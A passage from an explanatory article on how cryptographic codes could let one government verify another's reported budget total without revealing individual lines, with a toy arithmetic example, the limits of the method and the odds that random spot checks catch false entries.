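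To check the total, the rival multiplies the codes 4 and 12 to get 48, which leaves a remainder of 2. Applying the formula to the announced sums gives 2⁸ × 3⁶ = 186,624, which also leaves a remainder of 2. The match confirms the total of $8 billion without revealing whether the lines were 3 and 5 or 1 and 7.

With numbers this small, a government could easily find other amounts that fit the same codes. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method, to make that practically impossible. The government would also need to prove that no line was negative, since a hidden line of minus $10 billion would lower the total. Cryptographers know how to do this, and some digital currencies already use such codes to hide the size of payments while showing that no payment creates new money. No government seems to have used them to report a budget to another.

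Baker and colleagues want to use related techniques to check what AI chips are doing without revealing models or data. That depends on largely untested devices, which both sides would have to examine for hidden faults. Budget codes would be far simpler, because they require only arithmetic on an ordinary computer.

The proof covers only the arithmetic. A government could enter $3 billion for a project that cost $6 billion, and the codes would still match. Spot checks would help, because the government couldn't alter a line after inspectors had chosen it. If 20 of 200 lines were false and inspectors opened ten at random, they would have about a two in three chance of finding a false one, and the other 190 lines would stay hidden. But a state would probably insist on exempting its most sensitive lines from the draw, and it could hide a secret project in one of those or leave it off the list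 altogether.
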